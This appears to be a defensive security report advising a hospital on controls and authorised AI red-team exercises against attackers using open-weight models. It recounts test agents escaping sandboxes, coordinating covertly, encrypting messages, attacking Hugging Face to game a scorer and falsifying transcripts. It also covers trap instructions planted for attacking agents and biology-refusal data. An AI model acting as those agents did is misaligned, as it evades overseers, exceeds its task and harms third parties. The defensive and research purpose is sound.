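The hospital group's threat model assumes that the attacker's AI refuses no requests and that no provider can monitor the attacker. This rules out some controls in an ordinary security plan and weakens others. Most of the important controls are unaffected because they act on the hospital group's own systems.

### Controls that fail or weaken

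Refusals, account bans and withdrawal by the developer all fail against a private copy, as do warnings from the provider, which are easier to overlook. When Anthropic disrupts an operation on its own service, a target might hear of the attack in time, but no provider monitors a private copy. The hospital can still ask a web host to take down a fake login page, because that request doesn't depend on how the attacker made the page.

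Training staff to spot clumsy phishing emails still has some value, but any competent model can write fluent ones. Such training also covers a shrinking share of attacks. In the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, 6% of intrusions began with email phishing and 11% began with phone calls from people posing as colleagues or support staff (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

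Security software that matches files against known malware has a similar problem, because an attacker can now rewrite code with little effort. Sophos (2026), a security company, describes an attacker linked to ransomware who used AI agents to work on ways past security software faster than a human developer, who would have needed weeks. Attackers were already moving away from familiar tools. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, one popular attack program appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's cases in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Matching is still worth keeping because it costs little and catches careless attackers.

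Slow patching also loses value as attackers get faster, and here the hospital can do something about it.

### Fast patching

A patch removes the flaw, so an exploit for that flaw fails no matter how capable the model that wrote it is. Patching mainly blocks the break-in, but it often also blocks the later step in which an intruder gains administrator rights.

Two published figures for how long defenders have before a flaw is attacked differ widely, and neither is a safe deadline. Mandiant's average time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to about minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack as 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for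 months can pull an average below zero, while old flaws that attackers took up long after publication raise VulnCheck's median.

VulnCheck's breakdown is more useful than its median. Of the 495 flaws that attackers newly exploited in the first half of 2026, 23% were attacked on or before the day they were published, so patching could not have prevented those first attacks. For the other 379 or so, a hospital that installed the fix quickly enough would have been protected before the attacks began.

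Sources disagree about whether early attacks are becoming more common. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that attackers exploited 146 newly published, severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. Garrity found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. They could both be right, because Rapid7 counts only severe flaws, while Garrity's VulnCheck total includes many flaws in website plugins.

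Garrity concludes that AI's effect is overhyped, because attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. This rate is reassuring about the flaws defenders find, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to write exploits, whoever found the flaw. The data also stops in June, two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

Most organisations patch slowly. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list in 2025, down from 38%, according to CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, so the hospital's 30-day cycle is faster than that but still too slow.

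A directive that CISA (2026) issued to federal agencies on 10 June suggests a way to patch faster without fixing every flaw at once. It ranks flaws by whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing that fast, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

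The hospital should be stricter than the directive by treating any serious flaw in the gateway as urgent, because if it waits for proof that attackers are exploiting the flaw, it may be too late. It should also copy the directive's requirement to check, in some cases, whether an intruder got in before the patch.

### Fewer exposed services

Taking a service off the public internet stops attackers from reaching it directly, even if it has flaws that have no fix yet. Exploiting flaws was the most common way into Mandiant's clients' systems for the sixth year running, accounting for 32% of intrusions. Espionage groups particularly favoured gateways and routers, which usually can't run security software.

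*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of AI attackers in simulated networks, found that current models miss hidden routes into a system. This supports closing the routes that are easiest to find, though a better model may search more thoroughly.

This work mostly takes staff time and causes some inconvenience. The hospital has to scan its own internet addresses, find out who uses each service and switch off the unused ones. It can't close the gateway while people work from home, but it can hide the gateway's administration page and disable unused features. Chichester, the operations director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, "We can't patch everything." Some equipment will never get another update, and disconnecting it may be the only protection.

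### Phishing-resistant sign-in and least privilege

A passkey or hardware security key holds a secret that a fake website can't obtain. It signs a fresh challenge for each login, and only for the genuine site's address. Even on a convincing fake page, the victim has no password to type or code to read out. Passkeys and security keys also defeat automated password guessing.

Attackers then look for a way around the login. Kutscher describes groups that phone IT help desks to get past ordinary multifactor sign-in, and others that steal the tokens that keep a user logged in. The hospital therefore needs a reliable identity check before staff reset anyone's access, and short-lived sessions for important accounts. At $30 each, two hardware security keys for each of 3,000 employees would cost $180,000. Passkeys on devices that staff already have would cost less.

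Least privilege means giving each account only the access its job requires. The best evidence for it is a successful attack reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in a simulated company of 30 machines. The model broke into ten web servers through a flaw catalogued in 2017, then tried two known exploits to gain administrator rights. Both failed because the machines were patched. The model then guessed a default password and gained administrator rights anyway, because the web server's account had full administrator rights it didn't need.

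Removing such rights requires little spending on software, but finding out what each account does takes time. Some staff will also complain when a familiar task needs approval.

### Network segmentation

Segmentation divides a network so that a machine can reach only the systems it needs, which blocks movement from the first infected computer to the valuable ones. In the 30-machine trial, the AI attacker never found the one connection into the database section, so it missed 10 of the 30 targets. But the trial lasted only an hour, and the connection was open to anyone who found it.

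The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview often got stuck when the UK's tests introduced segmentation or other complexity, especially between office and industrial systems. That evidence is now weaker because a later version of the model completed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which The Decoder describes as a simulated industrial control system. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts were therefore probably too optimistic about how reliably segmentation stops attackers. More realistically, segmentation forces the intruder to make more attempts, which gives the hospital more chances to notice.

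Separating patient records is also the slowest of these projects. It takes six months in the hospital's plan because staff must learn which systems need to communicate before blocking all other connections.

### Memory-safe code

Many serious exploits work by making a program read or write outside the memory it should use. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most of these errors, leaving fewer flaws that an attacker's model could use to take control of a machine. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC wants suppliers to adopt memory safety and containment technologies such as CHERI, a processor design that limits which memory each part of a program can use.

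Memory safety doesn't prevent default passwords or programs that run whatever text a stranger sends them. The AI attacker got into the web servers through a 2017 flaw in Struts, which is written in Java, a memory-safe language.

Rewriting old software is expensive, and a hospital can't do it for its suppliers. But when it replaces the gateway, it can ask about memory safety and prefer a supplier that has rewritten the parts facing the internet.

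### Tested backups

Backups reduce the damage from encryption, the last step of a ransomware attack, but only if the attacker can't reach them. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 deliberately attacked backup systems and deleted copies from cloud storage. The recommended defence is to keep backups in immutable storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a copy for a set period, and to manage them through accounts separate from the ones that run the office network.

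In the hospital example, an attacker who reaches the last step has an 80% chance of encrypting systems and defeating the backups. If isolated backups cut that to 40%, the expected annual loss with 30-day patching and unrestricted AI help halves to about $2.2 million. The saving would be smaller in practice, because attackers can still threaten to publish stolen records.

The main expense of backups is storage, followed by staff time to practise restoring from them. A hospital that has never restored its medication system doesn't know whether doing so would take hours or weeks.

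### Detection based on behaviour

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches what programs and accounts do. It might detect a receptionist's computer collecting passwords, even if the program responsible is new. It mainly blocks what attackers do after breaking in. *AgentCyberRange* found that AI attackers could alter their code to get past some defences on individual machines, but left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure.

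In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested Microsoft's commercial product against NodeZero, an automated attack tool, in a network of eight machines. In early trials, Microsoft's automatic response locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped password theft, so several runs in a row produced almost nothing. The researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, so this result went against their employer's product.

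It doesn't show how often the software would stop a new intruder. Accumulated alerts from previous runs had put the machines on high alert, and the researchers had to clear those alerts before attacks could proceed normally. A hospital's network would start at a lower alert level.

Prinos and Brush also cite less encouraging research. Three products' detection rules covered only 48% to 55% of the attack techniques in the MITRE catalogue. Analysts in another study received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13, came from real attacks.

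Attacks can move so quickly that it is risky to rely on people to read every alert. The median time between one criminal group breaking in and passing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. Check Point's *What OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s testing incidents really teach defenders* reports more than 17,000 attacker actions in one weekend during the intrusion at Hugging Face, or about six a minute averaged over 48 hours.

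The hospital should therefore let the software isolate an ordinary office computer without waiting for approval. It should be more careful about automatically isolating machines that treat patients, because a false alarm there could do harm. Microsoft recommends watching each new rule for 30 days before letting it block anything, so careful tuning takes continuing work. That work is worthwhile because catching a single failed attempt can end the attack.

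### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could defend networks. Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour each, and the table shows how many targets it captured. The costs are for Opus 4.6 as the defender.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
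| AI defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $10.39 |
| AI defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $11 and $63 |
| One AI defender with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $2.81 and $1.31 |

Defending a single machine achieved little because the attacker used the same flaw on a neighbouring server. Defending the whole network stopped the attack and cost less than a lunch. The defenders used ordinary measures, such as firewall rules and tighter login settings, which people could have applied in advance.

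A hospital could not expect to match the zeros. In the larger network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so completely that every server became unreachable. A hospital that did the same would lock out its own staff. The defenders also knew the network's layout and had administrator access from the start.

Results were mixed on a more realistic company network, where defenders had a 30-minute head start. Opus 4.6 cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed. A smaller model, which an organisation could run privately, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. But it locked itself out and failed to change stolen passwords, so the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. The researchers' headline claim that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55% leaves out this failure and the single-machine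 results.

An AI defender could help the hospital find weak settings and suggest changes. Letting it change firewalls throughout a working hospital would need much stronger evidence.

### Decoys and traps

A decoy is a fake server, file or password that no employee has a reason to use. Almost any contact with it is suspicious, so its alerts are much easier to handle than the thousands from ordinary detection software. Decoys should work well against AI agents that explore widely and try whatever credentials they find. In the 30-machine trial, the attacker reached employees' machines using login keys it found on the web servers. A fake key in the same folder could have raised an alarm.

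Decoys work better against intruders who explore more machines. Suppose the hospital hides 3 decoys among 30 real machines. An intruder who picks 10 of the 33 at random has a 68% chance of touching at least one decoy, compared with 26% for one who picks only 3. An intruder who already knows where the patient records are may touch none.

VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines on the internet as decoys to see who attacks them. These recorded attacks on 61 (12%) of the 495 flaws that Garrity counted. That is useful warning for those flaws, but it also shows another limit of decoys, which is that recording no attacks is poor evidence that nobody is attacking.

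Some traps target the model itself. A defender might plant text that tells an attacking agent to stop or directs it to a false server. A safeguard-free model may still follow instructions it finds, because removing refusals doesn't teach it to distrust them. But an attacker with a private copy can practise against such traps unnoticed, and can add a filter or train the model to ignore them. The traps won't affect human attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allowed their AI defenders to set up decoys, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of decoys from that of firewalls and other changes.

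Decoys are cheap enough to try once the basic controls are in place. The hospital should keep them away from real patient data and give them no route into the rest of the network, in case an intruder takes one over.

### What governments advised in 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It urges leaders to reduce exposed systems, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, strengthen control over who can sign in, and prepare for incidents. It says AI will transform cyber risk within months, but doesn't mention open-weight models. Lawfare reads the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive AI out of the wrong hands. That is a reasonable inference, though the agencies don't put it that way.

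The NCSC gave more detailed advice about a coming rush of security fixes. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, it advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems, turn on automatic updates where possible and replace equipment that no longer gets fixes. In an earlier assessment of threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups other than the most capable states to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. CISA's notice about its June directive mentions AI as a reason for urgency but doesn't distinguish between hosted and open-weight models.

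Australia's ASD gave the most direct warning. It wrote in April that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's methods of finding flaws with cheap open-weight models, and concluded that it was "no longer safe" to assume attackers would be many months behind. AISI's later estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag supports that warning for some skills.

The practical advice is much the same whether or not an agency names open-weight models. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, also recommends segmentation, multifactor sign-in and removing unused software. techUK, a trade association, reports that the British government told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. None of these measures depends on a provider's safeguards. Guidance that leaves out open-weight models could still mislead a board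 about the timing of the threat, since the board might think that only a few vetted organisations have dangerous models.

### Removing altered models from hosting platforms

A hosting platform can delete a safeguard-free model, which makes it harder for a novice to find and prevents some people from downloading it by accident. But the platform can't recall existing copies, some of which are on other platforms.

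Removing only some copies of a model achieves little when there are many. If ten sites hold the same model and each independently has a 90% chance of deleting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one copy stays online. Someone can also cheaply make a new safeguard-free copy, or use a cover story to get past an unaltered copy's safeguards.

Deletion also affects defenders who use these models to reproduce attacks or examine stolen data. A platform could limit that harm by giving verified researchers access, but they would then depend on the platform's decisions.

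Services that run altered models for customers are a more promising target. A novice who can't afford suitable hardware needs such a service, and closing it ends the novice's access at once. To regain access, the novice would have to find and pay for another. Even so, removals shouldn't lead the hospital to lower its estimate of the criminal crew's abilities, since a crew that can rent its own processors needs neither the platform nor the service.

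### What to do first

In August, ASD (2026) published guidance for company boards that starts with securing the attack surface. According to a summary by Data#3 (2026), an Australian IT supplier, reducing software flaws is also an immediate priority, followed by work on old equipment, access controls and incident plans, then AI for defence, and finally modernisation. This order is sensible, but backups and segmentation should start earlier than such a list might suggest. Backups limit the loss when everything else fails, and segmentation takes too long to leave until later.

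A small clinic with no security staff should choose controls that keep working without much attention:

1. Turn on automatic updates, replace unsupported equipment and close any remote access that nobody needs.
2. Use passkeys for email, remote access and administrator accounts.
3. Keep a backup that office accounts can't delete, and restore it at least once.
4. Remove administrator rights from everyday accounts.
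5. Pay a supplier to monitor the computers, if there is money left.

The clinic may also get faster fixes by using large cloud services. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for the US government, requires its suppliers to adopt rules in line with CISA's directive by 7 December 2026. In the UK, the NCSC's Early Warning service is free.

The hospital group has staff who can work on several projects at once, and more systems that an intruder could reach:

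1. List everything that the internet can reach, remove what it can and set a three-day deadline for serious flaws in the rest.
2. Move backups and the systems that control other machines out of reach of ordinary office accounts.
3. Start dividing the network now, beginning with patient records and medication systems.
4. Give administrators security keys first, then everyone else, and tighten the help desk's identity checks.
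5. Allow automatic isolation of office computers, and have staff tune the detection rules.
6. Add decoys, and ask about memory safety whenever a contract comes up for renewal.

Both organisations also need to know when a control has stopped working, because some failures stay hidden until an attack or an exercise exposes them.

| Control | Attack step it blocks | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
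| Fast patching | Break-in, gaining administrator rights | A serious flaw is still open after its deadline, or logs show an intruder arrived before the fix |
| Fewer exposed services | First contact | An outside scan finds a service missing from the organisation's list |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Use of stolen or guessed passwords | Somebody signs in without a key, or from a new device just after a help-desk reset |
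| Least privilege | Gaining administrator rights | An ordinary account changes security settings |
| Segmentation | Moving to other machines | An office computer connects to a medication server |
| Memory-safe code | Turning a flaw into control | The supplier issues a memory-error fix for a part it had called safe |
| Tested backups | Encryption and extortion | A practice restore fails or takes longer than the hospital can work on paper |
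| Behaviour-based detection | Most steps after the break-in | An outsider reports the intrusion first |
| Decoys | Exploring the network | Investigators find an intruder who triggered none of them |

In 2025, the organisations that Mandiant investigated found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves only 52% of the time. Once they find an intrusion, they also need records that go back far enough to trace it. Kutscher reports that some espionage groups stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A hospital with that policy might remove the intruder but never learn which control had failed.

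## Testing defences with a safeguard-free model

The hospital group could find out which controls fail before an intruder does by building a copy of its network and having a team attack it with an AI agent. The test is useful only if the agent attacks as hard as a criminal's would, and a hosted model with safeguards may not attack at all.

### When a refusal looks like a defence

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

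That problem would have been hard for SaferAI to miss. Occasional refusals are more misleading, because the exercise runs to the end and the total looks normal. Suppose the hospital asks a guarded model to attack 20 times, and the model refuses 12 times, attacks 8 times and reaches the patient records twice. If the hospital reports that 18 of 20 attacks failed, the success rate appears to be 10%. But the defences faced only 8 attacks, and 2 of those succeeded, so the rate is 25%.

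A model may also refuse partway through. If it breaks in, explores the network and then declines to copy the records, the hospital's logs show an intrusion that ended before any records were copied, and the team may credit segmentation for stopping it. The team therefore has to read the transcript of each run and sort the runs by how they ended.

| How the run ended | What it shows about the defences |
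|---|---|
| The agent reached its goal | They failed |
| A control blocked the agent, or staff cut it off | That control worked in this run |
| The model refused | Nothing about the steps it declined; repeat with another model |
| The agent software crashed or time ran out | Little, because an attacker could try again |
| The agent gave up with a route still open | Little, because a better model might find the route |

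### How OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face

Testing with a safeguard-free model has its own dangers, and the best-documented case began inside OpenAI. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The company had switched off its blocking classifiers so that the scores would reflect what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, but they escaped through a package store on OpenAI's network from which they could fetch software.

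There had been warnings since May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store and some used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The store crashed on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

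OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway.

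On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's processing servers disclose internal secrets, and then found a way to run commands on those servers. Within 13 hours of running code on the first server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

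The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The agents reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking benchmarks.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the stronger motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. Their account is probably better founded, because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, while Hugging Face had to work mainly from traces of the attack.

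Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company stepped in to stop the attack, although activity had already dropped on 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not identify the attacker or the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data. OpenAI did not connect the breach to an attack on its own systems until 20 July, when staff investigating that attack found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

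During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave the company. Using this model, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The model also helped to decipher most of the instructions that the agents had encrypted.

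### Planning an authorised exercise

The hospital's threat model assumes a criminal crew with GLM-5.3, so a private copy of GLM-5.3 is the obvious choice for simulating the attacker. Pogorelec reports that the official version refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, so the hospital probably doesn't need an altered copy. Using the developer's own file also avoids the risk of a backdoor in a stranger's version. The team should compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. The team should also run the model itself rather than rely on a host, since a host can unknowingly serve an altered copy, as happened at Prime Intellect.

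Vetted access to a stronger hosted model gives a better idea of what criminals may have in four to seven months. However, the provider will see the exercise, and some restrictions will remain. Anthropic forbids extortion even in its highest tier, so the team should ask beforehand whether it may simulate the ransomware stage.

The copy of the network needs its own software store and login system, with no connection to the live hospital. A second firewall, controlled by different administrators, should block traffic if the first fails. The copy should contain invented patient records and new passwords, since OpenAI's agents used real credentials wherever they found them. The team should also wipe everything after each run, because on 19 July another group of OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

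Isolation becomes more important as the defences improve, because a well-defended hospital network may give an agent a task it can't complete, and the agent may then look for a way around the exercise. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI counted, 198 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Each run should have a time limit, and the instructions should say that "no route found" is an acceptable answer.

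The written scope lists the systems, dates and permitted actions, and the outside companies that have agreed to take part. Outside companies matter because OpenAI's agents used another company's cloud customer as a base for the attack. The agent's instructions should include the scope, but the firewall has to enforce it.

Irregular's tests show that GLM-5.3 can ignore a plain instruction when doing so helps it finish a task. The company explicitly told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. This harmed nobody, and it is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 would attack a machine that was off limits. Instructions are still worth writing. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and agent software from its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate.

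One named person should be on duty throughout, with the authority to end the exercise and a switch that the agent can't reach. OpenAI's on-call staff had a chance to stop a run on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The hospital can be stricter and stop the exercise whenever the agent contacts anything outside the copy, because a run is easy to repeat.

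The team should record how many steps the agent completed, when staff first noticed it, when they contained it, what the run cost and whether the agent tried to go outside the test's scope. These records should come from the network and the defenders' tools, because an agent may tamper with its own records and a separate set would show whether it had. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see.

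Counting the steps a model completes matters because it can expose a weakness without finishing any attack, as GLM-5.2 did when it completed only the early stages of Irregular's scenarios. A hospital that recorded only complete attacks would score that result as zero and leave the gateway unchanged.

Testers should set a target for time to detection. OpenAI's agents went from one server to administrator access in less than 13 hours, over a weekend, so a team that reads alerts on Monday morning would have been too late. Some runs should take place at night or on a weekend, without warning the staff who monitor alerts. The results should list undetected runs separately, since they have no detection time to average.

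### What ten failed attacks prove

Suppose the hospital runs ten full attacks on the copy and all of them fail. The success rate in the exercise is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At that rate, *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. The last column below applies each bound to the 3.48 attempts a year in the hospital's threat model.

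| Full attacks, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one successful attack in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 93% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 30 | 10% | 29% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |

A network can withstand ten test attacks and still be one that criminals would probably break into within a year. In the threat model, each attempt has a 12.8% chance of success. At that rate, a hospital would withstand all ten test attacks about one time in four, but it would almost never withstand 100.

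Refusals weaken the evidence further. If the model refused in six of the ten runs, the defences faced only four attacks, and the bound rises from 26% to 53%.

Controls deep inside the network get the fewest tests. If only three of ten attacks reach the barrier around the patient records, and it stops all three, the upper bound on the chance that an attack gets past it is 63%. The team can test the barrier more often by starting some runs from an office computer that it treats as already compromised.

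The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Files left from an earlier attack can help the next agent, as they did at OpenAI, while old alerts can help the defenders. Even with clean runs, the bound applies only to the model, tools and network in the exercise. Kimi K3 failed to fully exploit any of 41 browser flaws, which gives an upper bound of 7% for similar flaws. GLM-5.3, a slightly newer model, succeeded in 12% of attempts at the same flaws, though under different test conditions. The hospital should repeat the exercise when a clearly better open-weight model appears.

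A hundred runs are affordable. They would cost $4,600 at the $46 that AISI paid for a long GLM-5.2 attack through a hosting provider. On 16 rented H100s, eight-hour attacks run one at a time would take 33 days and cost about $35,000. Running ten at once would reduce both figures to about a tenth if the hardware could keep up, but the hospital would need ten separate copies of the network. Spending an hour reading the records of each run, at $150 an hour, would add $15,000. A hospital that can afford only ten runs should use them to find weaknesses and avoid quoting a success rate.

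### Whether open models help defenders as much as attackers

The Hugging Face incident supports part of the case for open-weight models. The attacking models belonged to a company that keeps its best weights private, and the defenders needed an open-weight model to investigate. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights but describes the danger as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

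The incident is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights specifically. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access program for cyber defence only after the breach. Joining earlier might have prevented the refusals, though Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

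Attackers can also benefit from an open release sooner than defenders. Fasano and colleagues contrast GLM-5.3's release with Project Glasswing, which gave vetted defenders a head start. An open release gives both sides the model on the same day, and an attacker can use a newly found flaw immediately while the hospital waits for a fix. But most hospitals were never Glasswing partners, and an open-weight model may be the only strong one they can use without applying for permission.

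The claim that attackers and defenders benefit equally is therefore doubtful for finding flaws, at least where the defender patches slowly. It is more convincing for exercises and intrusion investigations, where the defender needs to handle attack code and private data. Nobody has added up the gains on each side, and the balance will differ between a software company that can fix its own code in a day and a hospital that can't fix its software that quickly.

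### Access to arrange before an emergency

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to set up GLM-5.2 during an attack, but a hospital probably wouldn't have them. The hospital should also apply for vetted access to at least one hosted model, which may be better at the work. It should apply now because identity checks and approval take time.

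The hospital can reserve rented processors for the private model. Renting sixteen H100s for a three-day investigation would cost about $3,200 at October's price. Attack logs may contain patient data, so the rental contract has to permit processing it. GLM-5.2 stored at half a byte per weight would also fit on four GB10 desktop machines, which would be slower but would keep the logs in the building.

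The hospital should store the model file, its checksum and the software to run it where an attacker on the office network can't reach them. Staff can then rehearse with the logs from the exercise, which contain realistic attack commands and no real patient data. The rehearsal will show whether the model refuses, how long it takes and how often it reports a finding that the logs don't support. The model should work on copies of the logs and be unable to change live systems, because an attacker can plant instructions in text that the model will read.

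Someone on the night and weekend rota needs permission to start the model without waiting for a manager. A small clinic can't maintain any of this, but it can ask its incident-response supplier which model the supplier would use, where the clinic's data would go, and whether anyone has tested that model on real attack logs.

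## Biological, terrorist and fraud threats

Terrorists, fraudsters and people planning biological attacks can also use a model that refuses nothing, but it does less of their work than it does for network attackers. With agent software, the model can carry out much of a network attack by itself. It can't grow a virus, obtain a weapon or collect money from a bank, so these attackers still have to do things that defenders can see or prevent.

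### What open-weight models know about biology

Open-weight models answer questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens better than most specialists do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 100 questions about lab work with human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, although the experts answered only questions suited to their own fields. OpenAI had earlier found that an altered gpt-oss also beat experts on a written biology test.

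Refusals never did much to restrict access to this knowledge. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse from a member of the public. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of them and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%, compared with 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model. The most permissive model answered about 95% without being altered, so someone willing to try a few models may not need an altered one. The test counts only whether a model answered, so the answers may be wrong.

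These refusal rates are also less precise than they look. When Reflection AI ran the same test, gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the requests. The two teams used different AI models as judges, and one of Reflection AI's judges was gpt-oss-120b. Hosted models can also change. When Marshall and colleagues retested four of them within weeks, one refused 28 percentage points more often, while two others refused 12 and 15 points less often.

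### Whether the knowledge helps novices

AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. AI gave no advantage on one test where novices with and without it all received the main scientific paper on the subject, perhaps because they no longer needed help finding it.

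Laboratory work is harder for AI to assist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little lab experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 could also use the best hosted models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with AI finished the core tasks, as did five without it.

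People with AI got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' AI conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%. Some readers had reached a different explanation, that amateurs lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work.

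The 41% figure may be too high for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But the analysis weakens the trial as evidence about current models, and a new trial could find a larger effect.

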